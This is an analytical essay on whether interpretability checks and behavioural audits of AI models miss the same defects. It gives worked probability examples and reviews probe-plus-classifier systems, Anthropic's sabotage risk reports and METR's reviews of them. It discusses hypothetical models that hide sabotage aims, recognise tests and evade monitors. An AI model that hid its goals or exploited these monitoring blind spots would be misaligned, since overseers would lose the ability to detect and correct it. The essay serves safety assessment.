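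The distinction matters most when harm takes several steps. Suppose a defective model needs to commit three separate acts of sabotage to cause serious damage. The check and the audit can only stop it before release, so if it passes both, they do nothing to prevent any of the three acts. If nothing else intervenes, it has a 19.2% chance of completing all three. That is about 27 times the 0.7% (0.192³) that someone would calculate by treating the check and the audit as layers that screen each act.

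The same mistake overstates the risk when a single act is enough to cause harm. If a defective model makes ten attempts, ten fresh screenings would let at least one through 88% of the time, but the true chance is still 19.2%. The expected number of successful acts is 1.92 per defective model in both calculations, but the one-off tests leave most defective models with no successes and the rest with ten.

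A monitor that examines each use does get repeated chances to catch sabotage, but those chances may not be independent either. Suppose half of defective models use methods that the monitor misses 10% of the time, and the other half use methods that it misses 90% of the time. The monitor then misses half of all sabotage on average. If each model keeps to its own kind of method, the chance that three acts all escape is 36.5%. Multiplying three 50% miss rates would give only 12.5%.

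## How far interpretability checks and behavioural audits miss the same defects

Of every 100 defective models in the worked example, the interpretability check misses 64 and the behavioural audit misses 30, but the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 30. That number depends mostly on how well the audit detects the defects that the check can reach.

### Where the gap lies

The check covers 40 of the 100 defects and finds 36 of them. Suppose the audit is also good at finding defects among those 40, so that it misses 4 of them (10%) and 26 of the other 60 (43.3%), which is still 30 overall. If the check and the audit miss defects independently within the 40, the check finds only 3.6 of the audit's 30 misses, and 26.4 defective models pass both. The doubt after two clean results is then 2.8%, not much better than the 3.2% from the audit alone.

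Now suppose the audit misses 60% of the defects within the coverage and 10% of those outside it. It still misses 30 overall (24 inside and 6 outside), but the check now finds 21.6 of them. The number of defective models that pass both is 8.4, and the doubt falls to 0.9%.

| Out of 100 defective models | Audit strong where the check is strong | Independent misses | Audit weak where the check is strong |
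|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the defect | 32.4 | 25.2 | 14.4 |
| Only the check finds it | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Only the audit finds it | 37.6 | 44.8 | 55.6 |
| Both miss it | 26.4 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| Doubt after two clean results | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The check finds 36 defects and the audit finds 70 in every column, so a developer who reports only those two rates cannot tell which column applies. If *a* is the audit's overall miss rate and *a*ᵢₙ is its miss rate within the check's coverage, then:

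joint miss rate = *a* − *cd* × *a*ᵢₙ

The last term is what the check adds to the audit. In the first column, a check with a perfect detection rate would find only 0.4 more of the defects the audit misses. A check with half the coverage would find 10.8 of the audit's misses if it targeted defects of which the audit misses 60%. That is three times as many as the larger check finds in the first column.

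If an assessor updates on the audit first, they then need the check's miss rate among defective models that passed the audit. That rate is 88%, 64% or 28% in the three columns, although the check's overall miss rate is 64% in all of them.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assess seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five failure modes, including deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere.

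Their example of an interpretability method is representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's activations that represent concepts such as honesty and then alters those patterns. Their table lists only two failure modes for it, dangerous generalisation and deceptive alignment that emerges early, and their closing discussion mentions only deceptive alignment. They conclude that interpretability fails under different conditions from the other techniques and so deserves a place in a layered defence.

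Representation engineering helps with several problems, but it doesn't clearly support the sabotage claim. A hidden goal of sabotage is a kind of deceptive alignment, which is one of the two conditions where they expect the method to fail. Learning from human ratings also fails in both conditions.

Dung and Mai also leave out safety evaluations and monitoring, so their comparison contains nothing like a behavioural audit. They call the analysis exploratory, and each entry is a judgement of yes, no or unclear. An assessor cannot turn these entries into a joint miss rate, because two techniques with the same failure mode may still fail on different models.

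### Errors that language models share

A developer can use language models to question the target model, judge its answers and operate the interpretability tools, as the agent in AuditBench did. If those models make the same mistakes, a second audit by a different model may add little evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. Using an auditor model from a rival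 company may therefore give less protection as models improve.

The assessor needs the joint miss rate, which is how often both checks pass the same defective model, and these percentages don't measure it. A check that either passes or flags a model can be wrong about a defective one only by passing it, so any two checks that miss it make the same mistake. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint misses. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the gap reflects reasonable agreement about who suits the job, so it overstates the shared error.

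In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 0.003% of the questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

In the worked example, a single alarm is enough to hold a model back, so the failure of voting does not directly apply. This rule catches a defective model if either method flags it, but it avoids holding back sound models only because neither method flags any in the example. If the check and the audit each flagged 5% of sound models, the developer would hold back between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped.

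Overlap can also look smaller than it is. *Theoria* (2026) compares three methods for verifying written reasoning. At least one method erred on 15 problems, and all three erred on only 2. For each pair of methods, the problems that both got wrong made up 14% to 36% of those that at least one of the two got wrong. *Theoria* presents these figures as low because identical errors would give 100%, but it is more useful to compare them with the overlap that independent errors would give. Two methods that each err independently on 5% of problems would have an overlap of only 2.6%, so even 14% can mean that they fail together far more often than chance would produce.

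### Probes combined with text classifiers

The most relevant measurements come from systems that screen conversations for harmful content, because some of them combine a probe on a model's activations with a classifier that reads the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one such system at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to recognise harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared it with two small text classifiers of different sizes, made by fine-tuning separate language models. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain harmful information. For a fair comparison, they set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a standard collection of ordinary conversations.

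About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe alone, making it nearly as good as the small text classifier. A weighted average of the probe's and the small classifier's scores did substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small classifier's was also lower than that between the two text classifiers' scores.

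This is the best evidence here that reading activations can catch what reading text misses. The probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, and the two text classifiers were built from different models, so a change of data or model doesn't easily explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test set, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

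The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small text classifier's still does not give their joint miss rate, the share of exchanges that both miss. Suppose each missed 1.4% of 7,000 exchanges, or about 98. They would both miss one or two of the same exchanges if their misses were independent, and all 98 if their misses coincided. The correlation is not enough to work out where the true number lies in that range, because it summarises the scores of all the attempts, while the joint miss rate depends only on the attempts that score below both thresholds.

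Tests of the complete system add little on this point. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system without a probe. If the rate had not changed and the attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. The evidence for the roughly eightfold saving in compute is much clearer.

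Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, got the opposite result in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained something objectionable, such as harassment, and recorded how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". They also trained a probe on the model's activations as it processed the same question. A classifier they trained on both the Yes/No score and the probe's score did about as well as the better of the two alone.

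The two results are compatible. In Tillman and Mossing's OpenAI experiment, the probe used the activations from which the model was about to produce its answer, so if the model had misunderstood the passage, both scores would probably be wrong. In Anthropic's system, the probe and the text classifier drew on separate models. A developer who asks a model about its intentions and probes its activations while it answers is closer to the OpenAI experiment, and should expect the two checks to share more errors.

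How a system connects its two parts also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the text classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design with two thresholds, where a language model classifies only the cases that fall between them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probe sends its most uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system averages the two scores.

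These cascades save money, but the second stage cannot catch defects in cases that the first stage does not pass on. If the developer in the worked example audited only the models that the interpretability check had flagged, the two methods together could catch at most 36 of the 100 defective models, compared with 80.8 if both were applied to every model and their misses were independent. A cascade therefore needs a very sensitive first stage. Its overall miss rate is also a poor guide to how many defects the same two methods would miss if both were applied to every case.

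All these systems look for harmful or objectionable text, which is available to both methods in the conversation. A hidden aim may not appear in the text at all. Activations could then be more valuable than these experiments suggest, but the aim would also be harder to find with either method.

### Why the misses might differ or coincide

The main argument for diversity is that a model can conceal an aim in its answers while its activations still show signs of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes distinguished false denials from identically worded true ones, which is evidence that this can happen. If it is common, the interpretability check covers most of the defects that the audit misses, as in the third column of the table.

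The argument depends on the aim being active while the interpretability tools are running. If a developer runs the probe on the audit's transcripts, both checks use the same prompts. If none of those prompts elicits reasoning about sabotage, the model's answers will look normal and its activations may contain no trace of the aim. Using new prompts for the interpretability check would remove this overlap, but both sets might still leave out the situations that matter.

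Probes and audits can also miss the same defects because they are developed on the same models. Researchers improve both by trying them on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviours, and few collections of these exist. If the probe and audit teams tune their methods on the same planted behaviours, both methods get better at detecting those behaviours but may stay equally weak at detecting anything else.

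Auditors can also create dependence by using one method to guide the other. Following up a suspicious feature with targeted questions is sensible and will probably find more defects, but it is a mistake for the developer to then count the interpretability evidence again. Suppose the audit alone misses 30% of defective models, and guidance from the check lowers this to 19.2% because the auditors now find everything that either method would have found. Multiplying 19.2% by the check's 64% miss rate would give a joint miss rate of 12.3% and a doubt of 1.3%. But the check would find no further defects, so the joint miss rate is still 19.2% and the doubt is 2.1%.

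### Arguments with two legs

Software engineers call a safety case that supports one claim in several different ways a *multi-legged argument*. Regulators saw one for the software in Sizewell B's primary protection system. One leg rested on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that several diverse arguments of this kind might make high confidence easier to reach.

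In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) asked how much confidence a second argument leg adds. Each leg has evidence and assumptions. For example, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but only if the tests represent real use. If the assessor is 99% confident in that assumption, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, to 2%.

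Let *α* be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, and *p* the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the doubt after one leg is at most:

*α*(1 − *p*) + *p*

More evidence of the same kind lowers *α* but never takes the doubt below *p*. A second leg can. If *r* is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions, and two valid legs count for no more than one, the limit becomes:

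*α*(1 − *r*) + *r*

Bloomfield and Littlewood derive this second formula for a case in which the two assumptions cannot both be true, which is impossible for assumptions that are each 90% likely. It holds without that condition, though, and their numerical results stand. With *α* and *p* both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence, and two legs give:

| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
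|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as under independence) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The 90% ceiling comes from the cautious rule that two valid legs give no more confidence than one. If two valid legs made the claim certain, confidence under independence would be 97.2%, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think may be unrealistically optimistic.

Interpretability checks and behavioural audits rely on different assumptions, which makes a stronger case for interpretability than the raw detection rates do. A behavioural audit assumes that the model acts under test as it does in use, and running more test conversations doesn't remove the doubt about that. An interpretability check instead assumes that a sabotage aim would take a form the tools can read. Even a modest check can help if this assumption is likely to hold in the cases where the audit's assumption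 fails.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect such assumptions to be linked. If one proves false, that suggests "we 'do not understand things well'" in general, which should also lower confidence in the other. An AI developer who learned that a model had recognised the audit as a test would have reason to doubt the probe too, especially if the probe's training data came from similar artificial scenarios. Engineers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to require weaker assumptions and therefore more evidence for each leg.

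### When a clean result lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a two-legged argument as a Bayesian network. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. In other cases, a second leg that entirely supported the claim left the assessor less confident than the first leg alone. The formulas above can't show this loss of confidence, because in them a second leg can only help or make no difference.

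Littlewood and Wright's network combines testing with formal verification against a specification. As in Bloomfield and Rushby's network, an error in the specification makes the test oracle more likely to be wrong too. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification, and that any program passes tests judged by a wrong oracle. They describe both assumptions as conservative.

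An invented example with the same structure shows how favourable evidence can become unfavourable. It has 1,000 programs, 900 of them with correct specifications. Of those 900, 45 are faultless, 765 have minor faults but are safe enough, and 90 are unsafe. The other 100 have wrong specifications, and 40 of them are unsafe. For simplicity, the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is.

1. Testing catches the 90 unsafe programs with correct specifications. It passes the other 810, and all 100 with wrong specifications. The doubt is 40/910, or 4.4%.
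2. Verification against a correct specification passes only the 45 faultless programs, because the others contain faults.
3. Verification against a wrong specification passes all 100.
4. Among programs that pass both, the doubt is 40/145, or 28%.

Passing verification is strong evidence that the specification is wrong, because a correct one would probably have exposed a fault. It raises the probability of a wrong specification from 11% to 69%, which also makes the earlier tests worthless as evidence. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. If only 5% passed, as with a correct specification, the doubt after testing and verification would be 4.0%, slightly lower than after testing alone. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts assess real systems.

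A clean interpretability result could not raise the doubt in the worked example, because every sound model passes the check. A clean result can raise the doubt only if sound models fail the check fairly often and a shared problem makes both methods come back clean. Real probes can meet the first condition, because even on a sound model a probe normally raises some false alarms over thousands of conversations. No alarms at all may therefore mean that the probe has stopped working.

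Suppose the developer counts the interpretability result as clean only if the probe raises almost no alarms. In 10% of sound models and 10% of defective ones, something in training has made both the probe and the audit come back clean whatever the model's aims. Among the rest, the audit passes every sound model and 20 of the 90 defective ones. The probe comes back clean on 10% of these sound models and 5% of these defective ones, independently of the audit.

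| Out of 1,000 models | Sound | Defective | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Clean interpretability result only | 171 | 14.5 | 7.8% |
| Clean audit only | 900 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Both clean | 171 | 11 | 6.0% |

Either clean result alone lowers the doubt, but adding the clean interpretability result to the clean audit raises the doubt from 3.2% to 6.0%. Of the 182 models that pass both, 100 have the shared problem, and for those neither clean result is evidence of anything.

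The developer can guard against this by testing the probe on the same model with examples that should set it off. If the probe still responds, a broken probe becomes a less likely explanation for the lack of alarms. The developer can also investigate any alarms and count the result as clean if none reveals a defect. Sound models then nearly always pass, which removes the condition that the effect depends on. Even so, an assessor who sees far fewer alarms than usual should ask why before giving the result any credit.

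### Measuring the overlap

A developer can find out which column of the first table is closest to the truth by running both methods on every model in a blind test with planted defects, the same kind of test used to measure a detection rate. The two teams should not share prompts or findings, and the developer should decide in advance what counts as an alarm for each method. The developer should then report how many defects both methods found, how many only one found, and how many neither found, with a separate table for false alarms on sound models.

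The developer also has to confirm each planted defect without using either method, which is easy to get wrong. If the developer keeps only the model organisms that visibly misbehave in ordinary conversation, the test set will contain few defects that a behavioural audit could miss. The measured joint miss rate will then be too low, and the test will show little of what the interpretability check adds.

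Using both methods also takes more work than using either one, so the experiment should compare the pair with a longer audit alone. *B-CARE* (2026), which concerns errors in classifying the stance of a text, shows why. Two methods each selected the riskiest 20% of cases for review, and they caught partly different errors. But the combined selections could include up to 40% of the cases, and a larger review would catch more errors anyway. Combining the two scores into one ranking did not consistently give better results.

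The experiment would have to be large. The most useful figure is the share of the audit's misses that the check finds, which is 12%, 36% or 72% in the three columns. Estimating a share near 36% to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 90 defective models that the audit missed. If the audit misses 30% of defects, the experiment would need about 300 planted defects that are reasonably different from one another. AuditBench has 14 kinds of behaviour, and an audit that missed 30% of them would miss about four kinds.

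Even a large experiment can measure overlap only for the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant. Suppose that 20 of every 100 natural defects are unlike anything in the test set, and that both methods miss all of them. If the overall miss rates are still 64% for the check and 30% for the audit, the check must miss 44 of the other 80 defects and the audit must miss 10. If those misses are independent, an average of 5.5 of the 80 will escape both methods. An experiment limited to the kinds of defect among those 80 would give a joint miss rate of 6.9%, from which the developer would calculate a doubt of 0.8%. The true joint miss rate, including the 20 defects that both methods always miss, would be 25.5%, and the doubt would be 2.8%.

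## How AI developers' risk reports weigh interpretability findings

Developers release models before anyone has measured how far their checks overlap. In its published risk reports, Anthropic uses several kinds of imperfect evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, and it mostly states its conclusions in words such as "likely" and "very low". Interpretability played almost no part in the first of these reports, in 2025. By February 2026 it supported the argument in several places, but Anthropic did not quantify how much it added.

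### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic (2025) wrote its first report of this kind, a pilot, about the language model Claude Opus 4. It based its argument on three claims: that the model is unreliable at very complex tasks, that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning on them, and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood these pathways well enough to agree on a precise figure.

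The audit behind the third claim used more than a dozen behavioural evaluations and red-teaming techniques, as well as hundreds of hours of conversation with human testers. Anthropic writes that it did not "in any significant way" use tools that examine the model's internals. It hoped to use them in future reports, mainly to be more confident that a model was not deliberately undermining its evaluations.

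How much interpretability evidence an argument needs also depends on what else the developer knows. Anthropic doubted that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities, partly because it had already deployed similar models. Anthropic says that without that experience, it would have wanted to rely more on evidence from the model's internals.

### What the February 2026 reports credit to interpretability

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, working by hand and with partly automated AI agents. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic judges it "likely, though not certain" that the investigation would have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts. This judgement is in effect a detection rate. Anthropic also acknowledges a gap in coverage, because it does not think the investigation would be likely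 to catch misalignment that appears only in particular contexts the researchers did not study.

Anthropic also concedes that its methods cannot yet fully describe a model's goals. It compares this limit to neuroscience, which cannot rule out deception in people either, and concludes that it must look for several sources of evidence that agree.

Interpretability supports the argument in at least four places, and each corresponds to a different quantity in a Bayesian calculation:

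| Where it appears | What interpretability contributes | Corresponding quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | A limited investigation of earlier models such as Opus 4.5 | Prior doubt |
| Claim 2: the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | The investigation of Opus 4.6 | Clean result |
| Claim 3: the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | The judgement that the investigation would probably have caught a broadly active goal | Miss rate of the interpretability check |
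| Claim 3 again | Changes to the model's activations that make it less likely to believe it is being tested | Miss rate of the behavioural audit |

Each of these uses is legitimate, but a reader could easily give them too much credit. The second and third rows describe one piece of evidence, a clean result and its miss rate. The first row is separate evidence, but if the researchers used similar tools on both models, a blind spot in those tools would affect both results. In the fourth row, Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without the altered activations, and good behaviour in both versions is reassuring but not equivalent to two independent audits.

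Anthropic says that none of the first three claims is sufficient alone, but that together they make the chance of dangerous coherent goals very low. It gives no formula for combining them. It also describes its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings as all "load-bearing" for most pathways, meaning that a substantial change in any one could substantially increase the risk. This description doesn't specify whether the argument needs all four to hold or only one. If each deserved 90% confidence and they were independent, the chance of the argument failing would be 34% if it needed all four and 0.01% if it needed only one.

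For each of eight pathways, the report then grades the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. The model's apparent lack of inclination to sabotage counts as a strong factor for three pathways and a moderate one for five. All eight grades draw on the same alignment assessment, so a blind spot in it would weaken them all.

Anthropic publishes some detection rates, but mostly for methods other than interpretability. For example, its automated behavioural audit identified 7 out of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. That rate does not measure how often the interpretability researchers would have succeeded, and it matches the rate of the invented audit in the worked example only by coincidence.

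Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the company's models as a whole and repeats the sabotage argument almost word for word, including the judgement about interpretability, so it is not a second confirmation. The report says that the alignment assessment was not fully comprehensive. Vending-Bench 2, a test that was not meant to assess alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have expected based on its core alignment assessment. This behaviour was far less serious than a hidden goal of sabotage, but it shows that the assessment can miss concerning behaviour.

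### What the outside reviewers accepted

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed both the pilot and the report on Opus 4.6, with access to unredacted versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low but found the relative importance of the different kinds of evidence unclear. It did not ask for probabilities, but it wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which evidence would change the conclusion if it proved wrong.

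METR also thought that Anthropic might have overstated what its tests with planted defects showed. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would find rarer or more sophisticated ones. A more serious objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise a test, or to pursue a misaligned goal, without revealing it in its written reasoning.

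The review also found a problem with that written reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Training against harmful written thoughts makes their later absence weaker evidence, just as training against a probe weakens the evidence from that probe.

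Anthropic shared one version of the Opus 4.6 report with METR in February and another in March (METR, 2026). METR reviewed both and each time agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, gives a separate verdict on each claim. METR agreed with Claim 2, that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but its verdict was "Uncertain" on Claim 3, that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment.

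METR concluded that the evidence did not convincingly add up to strong support for Claim 3, mainly because the model may have recognised many of the tests as artificial and because the assessment had missed examples of mildly misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had hoped in 2025 that interpretability would help to close this gap.

The worked example shows how much that disagreement could matter. Suppose that some defective models can hide their aim from both the interpretability check and the behavioural audit, and that the check and the audit miss the others independently at the usual rates. The doubt after two clean results is then 2.5% if 5% of defective models can hide in this way, 3.8% if 20% can, and 6.2% if half can. An assessor who disagrees with Anthropic only about Claim 3 could therefore have more than twice as much doubt after the same results.

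METR could still accept the overall conclusion for other reasons, including that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR says it would have been less confident without that record. But any record of use is weak evidence that a model isn't waiting for a rare opportunity.

A smaller point in the review shows how problems in one experiment can reduce confidence in others. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had some methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A report that grades each experiment separately has no obvious place to record this added doubt about the other experiments.

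In 2026, METR came close to asking for a number when it pointed out that Anthropic never gives even a rough sense of how often a model would have to misbehave before this counted as a sign of dangerous coherent goals. METR also gives its own verdicts in words rather than numbers, but they can be negative. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

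### Multiplying terms that have no numbers

By August 2026 Anthropic had moved closer to a formula. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post about that month's Risk Report, Anthropic first separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately. It then divides the natural kind, on the eight pathways it considers, into three types:

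- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown, severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour in most contexts
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts

The risk from each type is the product of three terms, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail to prevent that harm. Anthropic gives most of the terms a verbal level. For the second type, it rates the likelihood of misalignment "very low" and the likelihood that safeguards fail "somewhat low", but according to the post, it doesn't state a level for the potential harm.

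Writing the argument as a product shows critics which terms the conclusion needs, even though verbal estimates such as "very low" and "somewhat low" cannot be multiplied. It also reveals that several of Anthropic's claims share the assumption that a misaligned model could not have hidden warning signs, since they treat the absence of those signs as evidence of safety. Anthropic's first claim, which the post calls the most important, addresses this assumption rather than any of the terms. It states that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for evaluating and controlling them.

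If the first claim is false, several terms could therefore be too low at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor is 90% confident in the claim. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of unknown, pervasive misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop the harm. If it is false, those chances are 10% and 80%. Multiplying the weighted averages (1.9% and 26%) gives 0.5%, but the correct figure is the weighted average of the two products, 1.0%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the case in which the claim is false.

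The post welcomes the attempt to formalise the risk but calls many of the arguments hand-wavy. That criticism seems fair for the individual levels, but it is less damaging to the structure, because an assessor with better estimates could replace the words with numbers.

### One verbal grade in numbers

Anthropic does not attach a number to "likely, though not certain", so the range used here is only an illustration. If the phrase means a detection rate of 55% to 95% for broadly active goals, and there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is between 0.45 and 0.05. If every possible sabotage aim were broadly active, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of such an aim to between 4.8% and 0.6%. Two readers who both accept Anthropic's wording could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of more than eight.

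Suppose also that "not likely", the judgement about aims active only in contexts that the researchers did not study, means between 5% and 45%. If *b* is the share of possible sabotage aims that are broadly active, then:

miss rate = 1 − [*b* × detection rate for broad aims + (1 − *b*) × detection rate for the others]

The table uses this formula with a starting doubt of 10%. The lower figure in each range uses the most favourable reading of both phrases, and the higher figure uses the least favourable. The last two columns also include the clean behavioural audit from the worked example, which alone would leave a doubt of 3.2%.

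| Share of aims that are broadly active | Doubt after the interpretability result alone | Doubt after both, if misses are independent | Doubt after both, if misses overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6–4.8% | 0.2–1.5% | 0.6–3.2% |
| 80% | 1.6–5.8% | 0.5–1.8% | 1.6–3.2% |
| 50% | 3.2–7.2% | 1.0–2.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.8–8.6% | 1.5–2.8% | 3.2% |

Even on the most favourable reading of the wording, the interpretability result adds nothing if at most half of the possible aims are broadly active and the misses overlap as much as possible.

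The share of broadly active aims can therefore matter as much as the meaning of "likely". Anthropic's argument against coherent goals corresponds most closely to the top row, because a coherent goal, as Anthropic uses the term, would affect the model in many contexts. A developer who claims that a model has no sabotage aims at all has to use one of the lower rows and defend a value for *b*. Anthropic instead assumes that Opus 4.6 may have undiscovered forms of misalignment that are rare and context-dependent, and relies partly on safeguards to limit the harm.

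The starting doubt of 10% is also invented. Anthropic would probably choose a lower figure, because it already considers dangerous coherent goals unlikely before any testing. A lower figure would not settle what the phrase means, because the least favourable reading of the top row divides a small starting doubt by about 2 and the most favourable divides it by about 20.

### Whether words are good enough

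The best reason to use words instead of numbers is that the evidence may not support anything more exact. People who agree that an investigation would probably have caught a broad goal could disagree about whether the chance was 60% or 90%, and a published figure of 75% would hide that disagreement. Readers might also remember the figure and forget the assumptions behind it.

Verbal arguments can also include evidence that is difficult to quantify. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic observed that Opus 4's very bad behaviour was often cartoonish and showed little competence. An assessor could reasonably find that somewhat reassuring without being able to give it a likelihood ratio. METR also didn't need probabilities to identify Claim 3 as the weak point of the 2026 argument, because Anthropic had written it as a separate claim that a reviewer could reject.

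When a risk report weighs evidence in words, readers cannot tell how many times the assessor has counted a weakness that several results share. For example, if a model can recognise tests, the behavioural audit is less reliable, and so are any interpretability results from the same test conversations. An assessor might reduce the weight of each result separately, reduce the combined result once, or ignore the connection, and could conclude "very low" in all three cases. In a calculation, the assessor would have to estimate the overlap numerically or admit to assuming independence.

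Verbal conclusions are also hard to compare over time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". That change could reflect a 50% increase in the estimated risk or a tenfold one.

Verbal grades also make corrections harder to assess. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system. Because the report graded the monitoring verbally, readers have to guess whether the correction matters. If it had stated a detection rate, they could have asked whether the rate still held and recalculated the risk if it did not.

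The objection about false precision applies most strongly to single figures. A developer could instead publish ranges for each method's miss rate and for how far the misses overlap, along with its estimate of the share of possible defects each method could reach. These would still be judgements, and the ranges might be very wide. But the table above requires only a few such judgements, and it shows that defining "likely" more precisely would help little if most sabotage aims were active only in particular contexts. A developer who saw that could spend the next few person-weeks studying more contexts.
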